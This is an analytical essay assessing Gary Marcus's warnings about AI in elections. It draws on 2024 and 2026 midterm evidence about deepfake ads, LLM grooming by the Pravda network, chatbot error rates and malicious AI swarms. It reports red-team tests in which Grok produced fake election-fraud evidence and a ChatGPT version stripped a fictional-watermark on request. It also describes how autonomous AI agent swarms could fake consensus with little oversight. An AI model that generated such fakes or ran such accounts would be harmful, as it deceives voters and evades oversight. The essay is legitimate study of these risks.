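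De Nadal and Jančárik say that material might be on WhatsApp and Telegram, which propagandists increasingly use and where outsiders can't see much of what people send each other. The Šimečka recording apparently spread widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. They are also sceptical of the reply that few people consume misinformation, because most of the studies behind it come from a limited range of countries and a small group can have a large influence on politics.

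How far this objection supports the stronger warnings depends on which fakes could plausibly stay hidden. In a competitive election, a fake that reached millions of voters would be hard to hide, since the candidate it attacked would have every reason to expose it. Many fakes that each reached a few hundred people in private groups could easily go unnoticed. The objection makes it more likely that the counts are too low, perhaps by a lot, but it doesn't make it likely that hidden fakes moved a huge number of votes.

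### How much any message can do

Simon and Altay (2025) relied less on counts in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. They reviewed evidence from the 2023 and 2024 elections and concluded that other influences had mattered more than AI, above all politicians' willingness to lie and break norms. They also used decades of research on how much campaign messages of any kind change votes.

The effects in that research are small. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections, and nine further experiments found the same. In another experiment, eight months of social media advertising aimed at 2 million persuadable voters produced only small differences in turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected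 no change in turnout or in how people felt about the candidates. American campaigns and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 elections. If professionals with that much money can barely move voters, someone using a cloned voice and an anonymous account should have even less effect.

The inference is strong for routine propaganda but weaker for a fake like the Slovak one. The experiments mostly measured ordinary campaigning, in which both sides say what voters expect. A recording of a candidate apparently planning fraud, released two days before the vote, is more like a late scandal than another advertisement, and an average effect of zero across ordinary messages doesn't rule out an occasional large one. Simon and Altay were also judging their own forecast, since they had argued in 2023 that the fears were overblown, but most of the experiments they rely on were done by other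 people and have nothing to do with AI.

### The midterms of 2026

The "yet" in their title leaves open the possibility that 2024 was too early for AI to have much effect on elections. Video tools were still clumsy that year, and campaigns adopt new technology slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan reject this explanation, pointing out that people had also predicted a wave of AI misinformation after the release of GPT-2 in 2019, after LLaMA in 2023, and when AI image editing reached smartphones in 2024. But three premature predictions don't show that the next one will be wrong, and the US midterm elections of November 2026 were a better test than those of 2024.

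Campaigns used more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in 2024. By May 2026 it had identified 33 such ads, backed by about $20 million. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that by October 11 the group had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, backed by more than $137 million. After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported a total from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads.

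The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) is based on ads that the group's staff find by following news reports about AI in ads, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for AI visuals in the advertising they already track. The spending estimates for each ad come from AdImpact, a firm that monitors political advertising. The group calls the result an undercount, because AI can do a lot in an ad without leaving a visible trace.

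The $187 million total is far too high as a measure of deception, however, because it counts the full amount spent on showing an ad even if AI supplied only a stock shot of a handshake. The multiple of 3,000 mostly reflects how close to zero the 2024 figure was. The total is also modest compared with other political spending. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) put advertising in US Senate races alone at nearly $500 million in less than three weeks of September.

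By October, campaigns had spent an average of more than $600,000 to show each AI ad. AI had made the pictures cheap, but campaigns still had to pay to reach an audience. Kapoor and Narayanan had made the same point about distribution costs in 2023.

More than 70% of the AI ads found by October 11 did not disclose that they used AI. The true share may be higher, because the researchers find some ads by searching for disclaimers and their sample probably overrepresents ads that have one. Most of these campaigns may not have broken a rule, since no federal law requires a disclaimer. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws for the gaps in disclosure. A label might not remove the effect of an attack. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor said in Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes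 this election*, that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave people with negative feelings even when they know the scene is synthetic.

The best-known ad came from the Texas Senate race between Republican Ken Paxton and Democrat James Talarico. Paxton's campaign released a realistic video of an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender. Rogelberg called the monologue "fabricated". Walker reported more precisely that the ad combined Talarico's real remarks, changed some of the wording and sometimes dropped the context. Talarico said his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race" and that he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation.

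Paxton could have made much the same attack by selectively editing real footage, as the makers of cheapfakes do. Using AI let him smooth the remarks into one continuous speech and add the crayon, but it also gave Talarico something to complain about. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, thought Paxton might have done better to present the real quotations without AI, because voters of both parties distrust it.

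Paxton posted the video on X, but his campaign spent almost nothing on advertising between September 8 and 27, apart from about $800,000 coordinated with the Republican Party. If the video reached a large audience in those weeks, it probably did so mainly through sharing and news coverage. The result in Texas can't show whether the video mattered, for the same reason that Šimečka's defeat couldn't.

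*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), published two weeks after the vote, drew on a meeting of researchers held a few days earlier. It dealt with chatbots and election officials rather than campaign ads. Only 8% of American adults had told the Pew Research Center that they used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions that people ask chatbots are factual. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots on how, when and where to vote, and found their answers right about 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish.

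These are mistakes rather than deception, but they can make someone lose their vote without changing their mind. If everyone in that 8% had asked one such question and received an answer, four to six in every thousand American adults would have got a wrong one. That could be more than a million people, though most would presumably have found the right answer elsewhere.

The midterms therefore show that campaigns will use AI, and that they took it up very quickly once they started. We don't yet know whether the ads changed votes. Spending totals don't measure that, and finding out would require surveys or experiments that compare people who saw the ads with similar people who didn't.

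### Marcus's own review

Marcus had assessed the earlier elections at the turn of 2025, when he reviewed his past predictions in the newsletter. He wrote that AI-generated misinformation had become "increasingly widespread", as he had warned in December 2022, but that its effects so far had been "less than I feared". He remained "quite concerned" and thought that people should stay vigilant. He also judged that his February 2023 warning about generative AI corrupting the internet increasingly appeared to be correct.

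This was a real but vague concession, made while he marked most of his other predictions as successes. He gave no figure for how widespread the misinformation was, and didn't say whether he meant effects on votes, trust or something else. He also didn't mention his 2023 forecast of a "train wreck", perhaps because he was reviewing his newsletter writing and had made that forecast in a radio interview. He then listed 25 predictions for 2025, none about elections or misinformation. He posted the letter from Argentina less than five months later.

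## Trust, polluted sources and swarms of fake accounts

Marcus has warned that people who hear enough about fakes may start to doubt real evidence, that propaganda may get into the sources chatbots consult, and that one operator with many accounts may make a fringe opinion look popular. Almost none of this would show up in an election result, so these warnings are harder to refute than his forecast for 2024. But researchers have tested parts of them directly.

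### Calling real evidence fake

The liar's dividend can work without an actual deepfake, as long as the audience knows deepfakes exist. On August 11, 2024, Donald Trump claimed on Truth Social that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake the crowd that met her plane at Detroit's airport a few days earlier. Thousands of people were there, and many of them took pictures, as did several news organisations. In Argentina's 2023 presidential campaign, supporters of the candidate Sergio Massa dismissed a genuine video of him as a deepfake.

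People have tried this excuse, but these cases don't show that it works. Trump disputed photographs of crowds long before he could blame AI, most famously after his 2017 inauguration. A crowd of thousands is also especially hard to deny, because so many people record it independently. The excuse should work better against a single recording made in private.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by calling true stories false in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then read a made-up response in which the politician called the story false. This denial won more support than apologising or staying silent. It worked mainly against written reports and mostly failed when participants saw video of the scandal. It didn't lower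 their general trust in the media. The video result is a problem for Marcus's argument, because deepfakes are supposed to have made people distrust video. But it may not last, because the experiments came before good video generators were widely available.

Fakes may also make people doubt everything else. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a deepfake of Barack Obama. Few people believed it, but the versions that didn't reveal that it was fake left more people unsure, and those people had less trust in news on social media. This gives some support to the idea that deepfakes do harm by confusing people rather than convincing them, though slightly lower trust in social media news may not be bad.

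In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested the effect of warnings by telling some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning didn't help people spot fakes, and it made them more likely to think real videos were fake. So warnings like Marcus's could cause some of the distrust he predicted. Outside an experiment, it is very hard to tell whether distrust comes from deepfakes or from warnings about them, because most people who worry about deepfakes have heard about many more of them than they have seen.

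Surveys don't show the collapse in trust that Marcus described when he wrote that "nobody will believe anything". The Reuters Institute at Oxford, which polls people in nearly 50 countries, found in 2025 that 40% trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in 2023 and 2024. The share was 44% in 2021, but it had already fallen to 40% by early 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The question is about trust in news, however, and belief in photographs and recordings could be falling without changing the result.

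### Propaganda written for machines

LLM grooming means publishing large amounts of propaganda online so that chatbots absorb and repeat it. The usual example is the Pravda network, more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. The sites published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach LLMs rather than human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). That paper describes a language model whose developers filter the network out of its training data. The network is the closest thing yet to the flood that Marcus predicted. The critics' point about limited attention doesn't apply to it, since a program that collects web pages can process them all.

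In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). A small study published that October, *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), found little evidence of grooming. It proposes another explanation, data voids, which are topics that lack credible pages, so a chatbot looking for sources finds only propaganda. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5% of the answers in that study repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites.

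The two explanations are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as something hostile states may attempt by targeting data voids. But the explanations involve different ways for a false claim to reach a chatbot's answer. If a developer trains a model on propaganda, the claim can stay in the model until the next round of training, and a large volume of propaganda probably makes the model more likely to learn it. If the chatbot searches the web to answer a question, a single page may be enough when there is nothing better to find. Filtering the training data can keep a model from learning the claim, but the chatbot can still find it through search.

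Published failure rates range from about 4% to a third, probably in large part because testers ask different questions and count different things as failures. NewsGuard tests AI tools on false claims that are already circulating, and its rates have stayed high. Its first audit, in July 2024, found a rate of 31.75%, according to Lawfare, and NewsGuard reported more than 28% for 11 AI tools in January 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that no model affirmed misleading English-language claims about US elections more than 4% of the time, though Muse Spark hedged in 22% of answers and Gemini in 18%.

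The most useful of these tests, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), compared chatbots with the search engines they are replacing. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. The search engines failed to challenge it more often than the chatbots did. A search engine counted as failing when every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links.

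For now, this counts against Marcus's claim that generated rubbish would make search useless. But the questions were all in English, and data voids are likely to be worse in languages with fewer independent news outlets. NPR also cites a study in Nature in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

### The Talarico video

A data void opened in the Texas Senate race on October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began. A video appeared on X in which a supposed former student of James Talarico falsely accused him of sexual abuse. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the video. It closely resembled the work of Storm-1516, a Russian network that had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, in 2024. X suspended the account, but copies with hundreds of shares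 were still online a week later, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026).

More than 850,000 people saw the video on its first day, before any chatbot was involved. The next morning NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence centre on foreign influence, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that AI had become a means of distribution as well as production, and gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

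Brandt's argument addresses the main objection to Marcus, that cheap content still needs an audience, because chatbots have one. But the developers are very unlikely to have trained their models on a video from the day before, so this looks like a data void rather than grooming, and Brandt too thinks that Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident. Nobody has reported how many voters asked about Talarico in those hours. The number may have been small, since only 8% of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots for election information, although AI Overview also answers people who only meant to run a search.

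Propagandists can also fill a void with articles in real publications. In October 2026 OpenAI announced it had banned accounts behind an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and pitched their work to editors. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the operation's articles, beginning in July 2025. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches. The bylines were fabricated, but it is less clear how much of the content was false. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while the operators' own social media comments drew few likes or replies.

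The operations reached readers through human editors who published their articles, much as Kapoor and Narayanan would have expected. OpenAI said the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Planted articles might be more useful to such operations now because, as ISD found, chatbots mostly cite news media when they answer misleading questions. There is no evidence yet that these articles have appeared in chatbots' answers.

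### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six chatbots on older falsehoods between February and August 2026. Its researchers posed as sympathisers, using the profiles and posts of real election deniers, and asked about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar stories. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, told Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that all six disputed every conspiracy theory, however often the researchers pushed back. He had expected the chatbots to give in when pressed, because they tend to flatter their users.

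The chatbots were right about the big claims but often wrong about details. A third of the answers contained a factual error, and a third had broken links or misleading citations. Half had at least one of these problems, and about a sixth had both. Some links were broken because the Trump administration had taken down the government pages they pointed to. Norden was reassured that election conspiracy theories rarely change, which means that plenty of rebuttals already exist. A new accusation about a candidate has no rebuttals yet, which may be why chatbots did well in the Brennan Center's tests but badly with Talarico.

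The results for images were much worse. The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok complied, and every tool given the prompts produced some convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes examples such as a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and an invented raid on people registering voters. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a watermark marking it as fictional, but a faster version then removed the watermark on request.

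When the researchers showed the fakes to chatbots and asked whether they were real, most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had made themselves. This is worrying for trust, because someone who checks a fake picture with a chatbot may come away more confident that it is genuine. Since August 2026 California has required companies to put provenance data in the images their tools generate, which is roughly the labelling Marcus had asked for. But the companies don't have to use a common format, and *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't look for the labels.

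Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the image tests on six generators in October and found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT now answered the prompts with cartoons. Gemini had dropped the visible watermark it used in the spring, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

### Fake crowds

Marcus's newest warning concerns accounts rather than articles. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which Science published in January 2026, describe what could replace the troll farm. Marcus is one of the 22 authors, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features:

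1. The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
2. They work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content.
3. They adapt in real time to people's responses and to the platform.
4. They need very little human oversight.
5. They can operate on several platforms.

Older networks of bots mostly posted copies of the same message, which made them easy to catch. A swarm could map who talks to whom, join a promising community, pick up its slang and spend months earning trust. It could try many versions of a message and keep whichever got the best response. Its accounts could also like one another's posts to make a view look popular to newcomers.

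It doesn't take many accounts to do this in a small group. Suppose 50 people post regularly in a local forum and 10 of them support a proposal. An operator who adds 30 fake supporters makes opinion look evenly split, at 40 against 40. In general, if a share *p* of *n* real members agree, where *p* is below one half, the operator needs *n*(1 − 2*p*) fakes to reach half. For a million people with the same 20% support, that is 600,000 accounts. This assumes that everyone posts equally often, but it shows why the paper emphasizes infiltrating communities rather than addressing a whole country.

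Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of fake accounts undermine the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's combined judgments to beat an expert's. The effect depends on people judging independently, so that their different mistakes partly cancel out. If each person gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, someone with no prior opinion who hears ten independent people agree should put the odds that they are right at about 58 to 1, since each answer multiplies the odds by 1.5. If one sincere person runs all ten accounts, the odds are only 1.5 to 1. If the operator would have said the same thing whatever the truth, the ten posts are no evidence at all, but they look the same to the reader.

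The paper concedes that real people on social media copy one another too, so they were never fully independent. It also predicts that swarms will harass journalists and politicians, keep communities apart by telling them different stories, and weaken confidence in courts and election officials. It calls these "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank and moderate posts. Platforms that lose users because bots flood them would have a reason to act, though perhaps only enough to keep people engaged.

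### Have swarms arrived?

Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst are bolder in the newsletter version, *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, where they write of "today's swarms, now emerging" and say the danger "is not hypothetical". Their main example is from July 2024, when the US Justice Department said it had disrupted a Russia-linked bot farm that used AI and had 968 accounts on X posing as Americans. They also cite a start-up that sells coordinated activity on thousands of accounts, leaked documents about a Chinese company called GoLaxy, and an estimate that about a fifth of the accounts or posts in conversations about major events were automated.

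None of this shows that anyone has used a swarm as the paper defines it. The 968 accounts had fake identities and AI assistance, but the essay offers no evidence that they adapted to their audience or ran without close supervision. An automated account may also be harmless, such as one run by a weather service.

Two of the essay's three authors have since been more cautious. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations first, in which people supply strategy, local knowledge and access while AI supplies volume and translation. The Iranian operation fits this description well.

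Their paper is about Africa, where Simon and colleagues' evidence from rich democracies may not apply. Only 36% of people there used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most common source of news in the 38 countries surveyed. That limits a swarm's direct reach. But the people who are online include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders whom people offline listen to, so a fake consensus could spread from phones to radio with no sign of where it came from.

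The critics' point about distribution still applies to swarms. A thousand accounts with no followers reach nobody, and the Iranian operators' comments show how easily that happens. A swarm might make it easier to earn followers, which took the Russian bots of 2016 at least two years. Nobody has yet shown that large numbers of AI accounts can do this without the platforms noticing, though a successful swarm would be hard to detect.

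### From judging content to finding coordination

In 2022 Marcus wanted platforms to remove misleading automated content and courts to punish the worst of it, which required someone to decide what was false. He and his colleagues now want platforms to look for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, whatever they post. Platforms would test their defences by releasing experimental swarms into simulated social networks. Researchers would get a legal right to platform data, and an independent observatory of universities and charities would publish evidence of coordination. Marcus and his colleagues keep one proposal from 2022, anonymous proof of being human, now as a digital credential tied to a single person.

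This avoids most of the free speech problem with his earlier proposals, but coordination is hard to detect reliably. Genuine protest movements also post in sudden bursts, and a detector strict enough to catch a careful swarm will misclassify some real people as bots. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate grassroots campaigns, and warn that swarms could game a user-rating system by approving their own posts and flagging their opponents'. They hope to make manipulation more expensive rather than to stop it.

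Requiring people to prove they are human raises a privacy problem, since someone has to issue the credential and a government could press the issuer for names. The essay would require proof only for "high-reach interactions", which protects most dissidents but perhaps not the most widely read ones. People could also rent out their credentials. If 10,000 people did so for $10 each, an operator would pay $100,000, a tenth of what the Russian troll farms spent in a month in 2016. The credential would not have stopped the Iranian articles, which real editors chose to publish, and it would not stop a politician from lying under his own name.

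Political misuse may be the hardest objection to answer. A government that can order platforms to remove coordinated accounts can have its opponents' accounts removed by calling them coordinated, and the Science paper warns that officials could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms. It suggests enforcing the rules through advertising markets and app stores instead, which gives a good deal of power to the companies that run them. It adds that domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools that help them.

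Researchers and companies already do some of the observatory's work informally. When the Talarico video appeared, a professor at Clemson University and the analysis company Graphika linked the video to Storm-1516, and NewsGuard checked the chatbots. The US cybersecurity agency that had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections did not respond when the Associated Press asked about this one, as MPR News reported.
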